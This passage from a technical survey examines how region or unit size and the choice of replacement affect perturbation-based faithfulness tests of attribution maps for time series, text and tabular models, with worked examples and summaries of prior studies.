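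GradCAM works only on convolutional networks, so Šimić and colleagues compared it separately on ResNet and Inception. When both region sizes were combined, GradCAM came just behind feature ablation, with an average rank of 1.7 against 1.6 on ResNet and 1.8 against 1.2 on Inception. With large regions alone, it ranked first.

They attribute GradCAM's first place to its blurrier maps, which they say capture larger areas of importance better. But the resolution lost by testing with large regions would also favour a blurry map, as it did in the worked example. GradCAM may therefore have come first because the large regions hid its main weakness, the blur.

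Feature ablation might also have become worse. By default it removes one time point at a time, so if the evidence is redundant, each point scores low even when a whole stretch is essential. The average of 50 such scores may poorly predict the effect of removing all 50 points together. Running feature ablation on short stretches, say 12 points long, would show whether it then keeps its lead in the coarse test.

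The choice between the two methods depends on what the user wants to find. GradCAM's result with large regions is relevant to finding the part of a recording that mattered, and GradCAM is also much faster. The small-region result is relevant to locating a feature a few points wide.

### Twenty readings against five

The test with small regions also has more readings after the intact one, 20 compared with 5 for large regions. Dividing by the maximum DDS makes the highest possible score 1 in both tests, but lower scores still depend on where the readings fall.

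Suppose that at both region sizes the order gap stays at 0 until 10% of the input has changed, then jumps to 1. With readings every 10%, the gap is 1 at the first alteration, so the normalised DDS is 1. With readings every 2.5%, the gap is 0 at the first three alterations. The weights of the 20 alterations are proportional to 20³, 19³, down to 1³, which add up to 44,100. The first three account for 20,691 of that, so the normalised DDS is 23,409/44,100, or 0.53.

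Other curves give different results:

| How the order gap develops | Reading every 2.5% | Reading every 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the first alteration onwards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 until 10% has changed, then 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Rises evenly from 0 to 1 at half the input | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 1 up to 7.5%, then 0 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The normalised scores are therefore not comparable in general. Coarse readings raise the score in the second and third rows. If most real curves looked like these, the harm from larger regions would be greater than the reported fall. In the fourth row, where the gap opens and closes early, coarse readings lower the score. Such a gap is most likely with a harsh replacement, which soon destroys the prediction whichever order the regions are replaced in.

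A tester can separate the effect of region size from the effect of the number of readings without running the model again. The tester takes the results for 2.5% regions, keeps only the readings at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and recalculates the score. Any remaining difference between these scores and those for 10% regions comes from the size of the regions.

The CMI also doesn't show whether the DDS or the PES changed. If the DDS were positive for every input, the PES would be 1, and a CMI of 0.7155 would mean an average DDS of about 0.56. The CMI would then fall to 0.62 if the average DDS dropped to 0.45, or if the PES dropped to 0.70 while the DDS stayed the same. The drop in PES would be more serious for anyone checking a single explanation, because the test would give the wrong sign for some inputs, whereas the drop in DDS would mean smaller gaps. Reporting the DDS and PES separately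 for each region size would show which had changed.

### Does a higher score mean a better test?

Šimić and colleagues recommend small regions because these give higher CMI values, which the researchers take to mean more faithful results. Some evidence supports this. On FordA with ResNet and small regions, the best map reached 0.4507 with the best replacement, while a random map got 0.0093. For an untrained network, the highest value with any replacement was 0.0059. Since random maps and untrained networks score close to zero, a higher CMI means a wider margin over a map known to be useless. However, they report this check only for small regions, so it doesn't show whether useless maps also score near zero with large regions.

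Šimić and colleagues' inference is harder to reconcile with their results for two deliberately bad replacements. These set a region to 100 times the largest absolute value in the series, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. On FordA with ResNet, both scored 0, as expected. But on Wafer they were among the most successful replacements, and with the MLP they reached very high averages that varied a lot between cases. The positive version was also among the best for the LSTM with large regions.

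Inserting an extreme value doesn't show what the model does when ordinary information is missing, so these high scores must have another cause. Šimić and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the MLPs had learned a spurious correlation that the strong replacements exposed. Another possible cause is that an MLP has a separate weight for every time point, so an extreme value may push its output up at one point and down at another. A map that gets these directions right could produce a large order gap.

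The CMI also depends on how many points the model uses. For ResNet on FordA, it was higher for recordings with a fault symptom than for those without. Šimić and colleagues explain that the model needs fewer time points to detect a symptom, so its output falls sooner. The higher score therefore does not show that the test works better for that class.

This last problem largely cancels out when a tester compares two region sizes on the same inputs, because the evidence is the same in both tests. The recommendation of small regions is reasonable for the cases studied, particularly with zero replacement. It would be stronger with a second criterion that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. For example, a tester could damage a good map by a known amount and check which region size reveals the damage most reliably.

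### Series with several channels

"2.5% of the input length" means something different in a series with several channels. Šimić and colleagues demonstrate their method on recordings from a wrist-worn accelerometer, with one channel for each of three directions. The classifier must distinguish epileptic seizures from walking, running and sawing. The researchers divide each channel into regions separately, then rank the regions from all three channels together.

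A region of 2.5% of the length then covers only 0.83% of the recorded values. There are 120 regions instead of 40, so altering half the input takes 60 alterations per order. They chose 2.5% because they consider larger regions faster but less reliable. They don't test another size on these data.

Dividing by channel helps show which direction of movement matters. The highest-ranked attribution method highlighted rapid changes in one channel for seizures and in another for sawing. For running, the model seemed to use all three channels. If the channels carry overlapping information, removing a stretch from one may change little because the other two still show the movement. A region covering the same moment in every channel would remove the movement completely, but would no longer show which channel the model used.

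### Tests without fixed regions

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, use attribution scores to choose which points to change together. They alter every point whose score is above a threshold, which they lower from the 99th percentile by one percentile at a time until the predicted class changes or the threshold reaches the 25th percentile. On a Ford recording, that means altering 5 points first and 375 at most.

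The step size is fixed at 1%, but the shape of the perturbed region depends on the map, as in the deletion test for images. In seven of their 16 replacement strategies, Schlegel and Keim do work on stretches of a fixed length (10% of the series), but they don't vary that length.

They count how many points have to change before the prediction does, and a low count means a good map. This is easy to understand but discards information. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.99 to 0.55 in a two-class task, the prediction hasn't changed and the input counts as unaffected. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, note that on most of Schlegel and Keim's datasets, no strategy changed the class of more than about 60% of the inputs. Šimić and colleagues object that the test ignores the least relevant points,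 so it can't show whether a prediction changed because the replacement was too harsh.

*Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023), also by Schlegel and Keim, builds on this kind of test. As Šimić and colleagues describe it, the indicator is high if the prediction and the explanation change a lot while the series itself changes little. Using it to compare region sizes would therefore put large regions at a disadvantage, because they change more of the series at each step.

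Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, used steps of 10%. According to Šimić and colleagues, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues replaced the most relevant features of artificial series with values from the distribution that had generated the data. That keeps the altered series realistic, but it only works if the tester knows how the data were generated. The features altered in one step don't have to be adjacent, so the results aren't evidence about the regions of 10% that Šimić and colleagues tested.

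In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2023), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues replaced points with random values from a normal distribution and added the same noise to the training data. This training has the same limits as the similar training for images. Šimić and colleagues object that it doesn't help when the model is already trained, and noise at scattered points may not prepare a model for a gap of 50 points. Baer and colleagues mention that Serramazza and co-workers later extended the test by averaging over several replacements and applying them in chunks.

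### Differences between classes and patterns

Baer and colleagues measure how much a map's score differs between classes. They calculate the order gap without the cubic weights, as a plain average over all the readings, and call it the degradation score. They then subtract a penalty for inconsistency between classes:

adjusted score = average degradation score − α × Δ

For two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between their average scores, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If a map scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, and the classes are equally common, the average and Δ are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0 when α is 1.

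Baer and colleagues tested ResNet and InceptionTime on FordA, FordB, Wafer and the seven-class ElectricDevices dataset. The replacements with the strongest overall scores often showed the largest differences between classes. They suggest that a network may associate a particular value with a class. If a flat line at zero looks like class A, setting the relevant points of a class A series to zero can strengthen the prediction even when the map is right.

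They took a reading after every 2% of the series, up to 50%, but ranked and altered the points individually, so the region size was always one point. Replacing points with zero did well here too, as did replacing them with a local mean. The mean of a one-point region is the point itself, so averaging over the region would have changed nothing. They avoided this by averaging over a fixed window of 10% of the series. A tester who compares several region sizes could do the same, so that the replacement doesn't become weaker as the regions shrink.

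This study's ranking of attribution methods also resembles the one Šimić and colleagues found with solid regions. Feature occlusion, which is close to feature ablation, and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods here, and feature ablation and Integrated Gradients came first and second for Šimić and colleagues. The studies differ in other ways, but which methods perform best doesn't seem to depend on altering solid regions.

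In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, the same four researchers then used artificial series to find out what causes the differences between classes. Each series has 150 points of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. The two classes contain the same kind of pattern but differ in its strength or length. Because the researchers knew the pattern's position, they could also measure how well each map located it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

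The results for one combination show how far the two measures can diverge. Both classes contain a trend 60 points long, which is twice as strong in one class as in the other. The attribution method is Integrated Gradients and the replacement is zero:

| Network | Trend | Match with the planted trend | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Weak | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| ResNet | Strong | 0.28 | 0.05 |
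| InceptionTime | Weak | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| InceptionTime | Strong | 0.59 | 0.72 |

With InceptionTime, the maps located the weak trend fairly well but scored no better than random on the perturbation test. This may be because setting points to zero can only make a trend look weaker, so the model keeps predicting "weak" however much of the trend disappears. Larger regions wouldn't solve this, because they would only flatten the weak trend faster.

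The results for ResNet on the same data were reversed. Its maps barely located the weak trend but got a good degradation score for it. ResNet may have used some other feature of the series, in which case the planted trend was the wrong standard for judging its maps. Šimić and colleagues raise a similar objection to such comparisons, because a model may need only part of a planted pattern, and a map that highlights just that part is faithful.

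The location measure was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for the other class in six. The average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

When the pattern was a raised level, both measures were fairly low and the classes differed less. The researchers think the maps highlighted the edges, where the level changes, and gave little weight to the plateau between them. Altering individual points at an edge would then have little effect, because the rest of the plateau still shows the level. Solid regions might do better, since a region as long as the plateau could remove all of it.

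Neither study by Baer and colleagues varied the region size, so their experiments don't test its effect. In the artificial series, they altered one point at a time and stopped when the number of altered points equalled the length of the pattern. When the pattern lengths differed between classes, they stopped at 30 points in one class and 60 in the other, so the two scores cover different shares of the series. Artificial series like these would suit an experiment on region size, because the tester could set the region to a quarter, half or all of the pattern's length and use the same stopping point for both classes.

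## Text: removing tokens, words, phrases or sentences

Replacing pixels or time points keeps the input the same size, but with text, a tester can delete a piece and close the gap. The remaining text may be ungrammatical, or it may be grammatical but have a different meaning, depending partly on the unit removed.

Language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Attribution methods for text usually score each token, and a tester can remove tokens singly or group them into larger units:

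- **Tokens:** removing part of a word can leave a different word. "Unwatchable" without "un" becomes "watchable".
- **Words:** removing one word often breaks the grammar without hiding the meaning, as in "the film was a waste time".
- **Phrases:** the sentence often stays grammatical. "Despite its huge budget, the film is dull" still works without its opening phrase.
- **Sentences:** the other sentences stay grammatical, but a later "she" or "this" may no longer refer to anything.

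Deletion also causes a problem similar to the border problem in images, because it joins words that were not adjacent in the original text. Deleting ten scattered words can create ten such joins, while deleting one ten-word sentence creates only one, between two complete sentences.

### "Not a good film"

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a review is negative and looks only for the words "not" and "good". The probability is 0.88 if the review contains both words, 0.73 if it contains only "not", 0.12 if it contains only "good", and 0.50 if it contains neither. The review is "This is not a good film".

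| Removed | Text left | Output for "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | This is not a good film | 0.88 | 0 |
| The word "not" | This is a good film | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| The word "good" | This is not a film | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| The phrase "not a good" | This is film | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Removing the phrase "not good" lowers the output half as much as removing only "not". Without "not", the word "good" is evidence for the opposite class, while removing the whole phrase leaves no evidence for either class. If a tester removes "not" and then "good", the output falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and then rises to 0.50.

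Removing "not" therefore shows that the prediction depends on that word, while removing the whole phrase shows how much support the prediction loses without the entire judgement.

The effect of removing a token also depends on how the software splits words. Some software splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't". In "This isn't a good film", removing the token "n't" leaves "This is a good film", but removing the whole word leaves the ungrammatical "This a good film". Other software splits at the apostrophe, and a model might still recognise the negation after only the final "t" is removed.

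### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two scores that many text studies now use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. A selected set of supporting tokens is called a rationale, whether a person or an attribution method selects it. The scores are:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

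sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the model's output for the predicted class j on the full text x, r is the rationale, and x \ r is the text without it. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the output falls when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the rationale alone nearly preserves the output.

In the film review, the rationale "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.76 and a sufficiency of 0.15. The rationale "not a good" has a comprehensiveness of 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0. The longer rationale is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, but worse on comprehensiveness.

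An attribution map scores every token, so the tester must decide how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first use the average length that people marked in each dataset. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that this makes scores incomparable across datasets. The alternative in ERASER is to use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, as in AOPC:

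average comprehensiveness = 1/6 × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ], summed over k = 0, 1, …, 5

If k = 0 is the intact text, the highest possible average is 5/6, as in the earlier AOPC example with five regions. Sufficiency keeps the same shares of tokens instead of removing them, so it tests the model on texts that have lost between 50% and 99% of their tokens.

### What 1% of a text means

One percent of a 1,000-token document is ten tokens, but 1% of a 20-token review is a fifth of a token. The ERASER datasets cover an even wider range:

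| Dataset | Average tokens per text | 1% of the text, in tokens | 10% of the text, in tokens | Average length of a marked passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 4,761 | 48 | 476 | 39 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 36 | 358 | 110 |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 8 | 77 | 8 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 327 | 3 | 33 | 31 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 3 | 30 | 22 |
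| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 16 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

The passage lengths come from the training sets. In Evidence Inference, the first 1% can be longer than a typical marked passage, so the test may remove a whole marked passage before its first measurement. In FEVER, 1% is about a tenth of a marked passage.

For short texts, the result depends on rounding. If the tester rounds up, the five shares of a 16-token text become 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, so the first two readings are identical. If the tester rounds down, they become 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8. The first two readings then can't show any effect because no tokens are removed, and the highest possible average drops from 5/6 to 1/2.

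Removing a fixed number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because eight tokens are half of an e-SNLI text but a tiny part of a medical article. DFKI lists another option, removing tokens until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total importance. This adapts to the length of the evidence, but it removes more text for a map with thinly spread scores than for a concentrated one.

The ERASER results can't isolate the effect of text length, because the models differed too. The attribution method LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.437 on the short texts of e-SNLI and 0.006 on the long articles of Evidence Inference. However, DeYoung and colleagues used the language model BERT for e-SNLI and a simpler, less accurate model for Evidence Inference. They suggest that models with poor accuracy tend to produce poor rankings.

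### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Deleting one word at a time can leave a model confident about text that no longer makes sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this with input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score and recalculated the scores, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They also explored several removal orders in parallel to find the shortest possible input.

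They used three tasks: SQuAD (questions about a paragraph), SNLI (deciding how two sentences are related) and VQA (questions about an image). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, leaving the paragraph, image or first sentence intact.

For one SQuAD question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, only the word "did" remained. The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortest inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

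Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly:

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model made the same predictions on both versions. People also had little preference between the reduced inputs and inputs of the same length made by deleting words at random.

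Input reduction resembles a perturbation test in least-relevant-first (LeRF) order, where a high output is normally evidence that the map is good. But the output can stay high even when the remaining words make no sense to a person, as the reduced questions show. This doesn't prove the map is wrong. In a question about where the Broncos practised, for example, "Broncos" had the lowest importance, and removing it hardly changed the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had never learned to lower its confidence on incomplete questions.

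In another question from the experiment, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A test that ranks the words only once, on the full text, may therefore be using an outdated ranking after a few deletions.

Feng and colleagues also trained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average length of the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The researchers always removed one word at a time, so the study doesn't show whether deleting phrases would have made the models less confident.

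### Out-of-distribution text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a different reason to distrust outputs on damaged text. If a model never saw a mask token while training on a task, its response to that token depends partly on its random starting weights and the designer's settings. An explanation based on that response partly reflects those factors, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

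To measure the effect, they trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on SNLI and SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and compared five ways of doing so:

- hiding the tokens from the model's attention mechanism
- substituting a mask token
- deleting the tokens and closing the gap
- setting their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) to zero
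- averaging the predictions over likely replacement words.

The same tokens were missing each time, so Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was. Hiding tokens and substituting a mask token worked best. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same data, deleting tokens and closing the gap was up to 4.72 points worse than hiding them. Averaging over likely replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it inserts real words.

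Hase and colleagues then added a damaged copy of each training text, keeping only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This improved accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points and cost an average of 0.7 points on normal text. It also changed the comprehensiveness scores, here multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | LIME, standard model | LIME, trained on damaged text | Best search, standard model | Best search, trained on damaged text |
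|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to reach. As with image classifiers trained on masked pictures, the models may have learned to use backup evidence, which would also lower comprehensiveness.

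The search in the table looks for groups of tokens that lower the output most when removed together, using the same number of model runs as LIME. Its lead on BoolQ suggests that scores for individual tokens can miss the effects of combinations, as they would with "not" and "good". But some of that lead comes from the search directly optimising the quantity the test measures.

The accuracy experiment removed at least 20% of each text, one token at a time. It shows that scattered deletions can produce unfamiliar inputs, but not how misleading a 1% deletion is or whether deleting whole phrases is safer.

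### Training on masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this kind of training to every level of masking. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they chose a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of tokens at random. On 16 classification datasets, this did not reduce average performance on unmasked text, although training took roughly twice as long.

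To test a map, Madsen and colleagues mask the top tokens in batches, for example 10% at a time, and recalculate the map on the masked text before each new batch. Recalculating addresses the outdated rankings that Feng and colleagues found. At every stage, they also compare the model's internal activity with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. Masked texts consistently passed this check only after the special training. Madsen and colleagues point out that passing can't prove that an input is familiar to the model.

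A map's score is the area between its performance curve and the curve for random masking, scaled so that a map that immediately brings performance down to its level on fully masked text scores 100%. On SST-2, a method that masks each token separately and tracks positive and negative effects scored 171%, and a search for the best masking order scored 187%.

Scores above 100% mean that masking part of a review hurt performance more than masking all of it. Madsen and colleagues explain that signed maps can push the model towards the opposite label, as removing "not" does in the film example. They use a fully masked text as the worst-case baseline, but with single-token removal it isn't always the worst case.

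As with images, the damage in training should resemble the damage in the test. Random masking almost never hides one complete sentence while leaving all the others intact, so a model trained with it may still react to a missing sentence.

### Removing part of a token

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid choosing a number of tokens to remove. They damage every token in proportion to its score:

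x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. For soft comprehensiveness, q is 1 minus the token's attribution score, so important tokens lose more elements. For soft sufficiency, q is the score itself. With a 768-element embedding, soft comprehensiveness keeps about 154 elements for a token scoring 0.8 and about 691 for a token scoring 0.1.

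Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test scores a real attribution map better than a random one, which they call diagnosticity. It was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, the soft version had 0.462 and the ordinary version 0.349.

These are improvements, but random guessing would score 0.5 without ties. Ties may explain some of the low values, because the formulas set negative results to zero and a tie counts as a failure. Even so, 0.529 is weak evidence that a test can identify a good map. The result also varied by task, from 0.406 on MultiRC to 0.649 on news articles.

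With soft perturbation, the tester no longer chooses a region size but must choose how to scale the scores. Doubling all the scores in a map, within the allowed range, leaves the ranking unchanged but removes twice as many elements under soft comprehensiveness, so two maps with identical rankings can get different results. *Noiser* (2025) applies the method to large language models and adds the two soft scores together, so its results also depend on scaling.

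The same study tested ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency at each rationale length separately. Scores generally rose as the rationales grew longer, while diagnosticity, which measures how well the test separates real maps from random ones, tended to fall. On MultiRC, for example, a length of 30% scored higher than 20% but had lower diagnosticity. Zhao and Aletras conclude that no single length is clearly best. Their results are also evidence against choosing a region size because it gives the largest fall in the model's output.

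### Comparing models with different limits

The highest AOPC a map can reach depends on the model. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that this limit averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. A score of 0.25 would be close to the limit for the first model but far below it for the second.

They illustrate the cause with two small models, each with four features. Both get 0.7 of their output from features 1 and 2, and 0.3 from features 3 and 4. In the "or" model, either feature in a pair is enough to produce that pair's share of the output. In the "and" model, both must be present. When features are removed one at a time, AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the "or" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "and" model, depending on the order of removal. Even the worst order for the "and" model scores higher than the best order for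 the "or" model.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Finding the exact limits requires searching every removal order. A text with 12 tokens has about 479 million orders, so for longer texts the paper uses an approximate search that keeps only the most promising ones. It reports that normalisation can substantially change which models appear to have the most faithful explanations. It also identifies eleven studies at leading conferences that compared unnormalised scores across models.

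Larger regions can remove the same difference without rescaling. If the tester removes features 1 and 2 together, and then 3 and 4, the "or" and "and" models give identical outputs. The AOPC, averaged over the two steps, is 0.85 in the best order and 0.65 in the worst for both models.

The difference gets worse if the regions pair the wrong features, such as 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The "or" model then scores 0.5 in either order and the "and" model scores 1. The upper and lower limits are equal, so the normalised score would be zero divided by zero. Normalisation can't recover information hidden by badly placed regions. It also doesn't make inputs more familiar to the model, since the search for the upper limit may favour deletions that confuse it.

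### Sentences in long contexts

A large language model may answer a question from several articles, and removing one token from thousands rarely shows much about where the answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses sentences as its default unit, though it also accepts words, paragraphs or documents. The aim is to find the parts of the context that caused a response, which may differ from the parts that support it. A sentence that the model misreads, for example, can cause an answer without supporting it.

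ContextCite builds a map by repeatedly removing a random selection of sentences and recording the probability of the original response. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 altered contexts were enough, whereas removing each sentence separately would have required 98.

Each sentence has an even chance of being removed, so about half the context is missing each time. This helps when two sentences contain the same fact. About half of the contexts missing one are also missing the other, so each should get a weight of roughly half the full effect.

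Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the map by removing the k highest-scoring sentences:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k)

A drop of 0.69 in the natural log of the response's probability means the probability has halved. The test removes more of the input if the map selects longer sentences, just as it does with larger superpixels.

A second test is a version of the correlation test described earlier. It removes random sets of sentences and checks whether the map's summed scores rank the resulting probabilities correctly.

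When the tester explains only part of a response, removing sentences from the context leaves another source of redundancy, the earlier part of the response. ContextCite keeps that earlier text when it calculates the probability of the next statement. If the text already mentions the fact in that statement, removing the fact's source sentence from the context may barely change the probability.

A sentence is also a coarse explanation. MExGen, the framework introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), can combine units of different sizes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen to score sentences and then the words inside the highest-scoring sentence, for SQuAD answers from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

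Suppose a context has 100 sentences of 20 words each. Removing each word separately takes 2,000 model runs. Removing each sentence, then each word in the highest-scoring sentence, takes 120. The number of runs MExGen needs depends on the attribution formula, but the example shows why starting with sentences saves time. This approach can miss evidence that is split between sentences. If one sentence names a company and the next gives its profits, searching only the highest-scoring sentence misses half of the evidence.

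### Comparing units on the same text

Hase, Madsen, Zhao, Edin and their colleagues vary the replacement, the training or the share of tokens removed, but keep the token as the basic unit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also try individual words instead of sentences. In their framework, this changes both the map and the removal test, so a difference in scores wouldn't show which change caused it.

*Enjoy the Salience* (2021) selects a fixed number of tokens, either the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the text or the continuous span with the highest total score. It trains a second classifier on these selections, but a perturbation test could remove them instead, to compare the effect of removing individual tokens with that of removing a span of the same length. To save computation, the paper's own removal test takes a measurement only after each additional 5% of the text is removed.

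ERASER also compares models that select a rationale before making a prediction. On Movie Reviews, a model that could select any tokens scored 0.914 for classification, while one limited to whole sentences scored 0.860. On FEVER, the sentence model scored higher, 0.877 against 0.719. The models also differed in their training, and on FEVER the token model used simpler word representations, so the size of the selected unit may not explain either result. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the amount of text each model could select may also have mattered.

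A direct test could use one token-level map to select about 40 tokens from each Evidence Inference article and remove them as separate tokens, as one continuous span, or as whole sentences of about the same total length. Removing random selections of the same shape would show how much of each drop in the model's score came from the shape of the removed text. Repeating the test with mask tokens and with deletion would show whether the best unit depends on how the text is removed.

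## Tabular data: single columns, groups of columns and random subsets

The order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. A bank could store income next to age or next to postcode and train an equally good model. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, note that tables have no natural spatial structure, so a tester can't build regions from neighbouring columns. A region is either a single column or a group of columns that belong together for some other reason. Columns in a group may encode the same variable, describe the same thing (such as payment history) or rise and fall together in the data.

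### One category in several columns

Most models need numbers as input, so a categorical variable often becomes a set of one-hot columns, one for each category. The column for the category that applies contains 1 and the others contain 0. If housing can be "own", "rent" or "free", a tenant's row contains 0, 1, 0 in these columns. In *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for benchmarking explanations, this encoding expands German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, from 20 columns to 60 (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022).

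Setting the tenant's "rent" column to 0 produces an impossible row with no housing category. Setting "own" to 1 instead produces a row with two. Setting "own" to 0 changes nothing, because it is already 0. With a ten-category variable, replacing a single column with 0 changes nothing for nine of the columns and creates an impossible row for the tenth. The tester can avoid both problems by changing the whole group together, for example by copying another applicant's category.

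A group of columns also needs a single score. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) removed one-hot columns as a group and summed the scores within each group for two attribution methods whose scores add up to the change in output. Taking the mean, as is usual, would rank such a group too low because only one of its columns is active, as with the image patch that had a single high-scoring pixel.

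Pereira and colleagues benchmarked explanations on 32 tabular datasets, in which 37% of the features were categorical on average. They one-hot encoded the categories, then adapted an image metric from Quantus by treating each feature as a pixel and replacing the features one at a time. If each encoded column counts as a feature in that test, some steps change nothing and others create impossible rows.

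### When either of two columns is enough

Redundancy can also hide the importance of ordinary numeric columns. Consider a model with three inputs:

f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

All three inputs start at 1, so the output is 1.4, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, because the maximum of the two is still 1. Removing x₃ lowers the output by 0.4, and removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers it by 1.

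A column's Shapley value is the average amount it contributes over all the orders in which the columns could be added. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ is added first contributes 1, and the other contributes nothing. Each comes before the other in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. The third column always contributes 0.4, so the Shapley map is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Removing each column on its own gives a second map, (0, 0, 0.4).

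| Removed in most-relevant-first order | Fall with the Shapley map | Fall with the single-column map |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two columns, one after the other | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| First group, with x₁ and x₂ grouped | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The map that puts x₃ first scores better after one column is removed, and the Shapley map scores better after two, so the overall result depends on how the tester combines the readings. Over the full curve, AOPC is 0.60 for the Shapley map and 0.55 for the other. But the Shapley map's order gap is −0.4 after one removal and 0.6 after two. With the cubic weights that favour early readings, the second gap gets only 0.30 times the weight of the first, and the total is about −0.22. The tester would conclude that the Shapley map ranks the columns backwards. Removing x₁ and x₂ as a group gives the Shapley map a gap of 0.6 at the first step.

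Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar crossover on an image of a handwritten digit. A map made by removing one pixel at a time produced faster change at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. They argue that the first method describes each feature in isolation, while the second better captures several features acting together. The two maps in the example above are likewise both correct, but they answer different questions.

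Grouping columns helps only if those that can replace each other are in the same group. If the tester groups x₁ with x₃, the Shapley map ranks x₂ first, and removing x₂ doesn't change the output. The redundancy can also vary by row. If an applicant's x₂ is already 0, the maximum comes entirely from x₁, and removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 1.

### Grouping correlated columns

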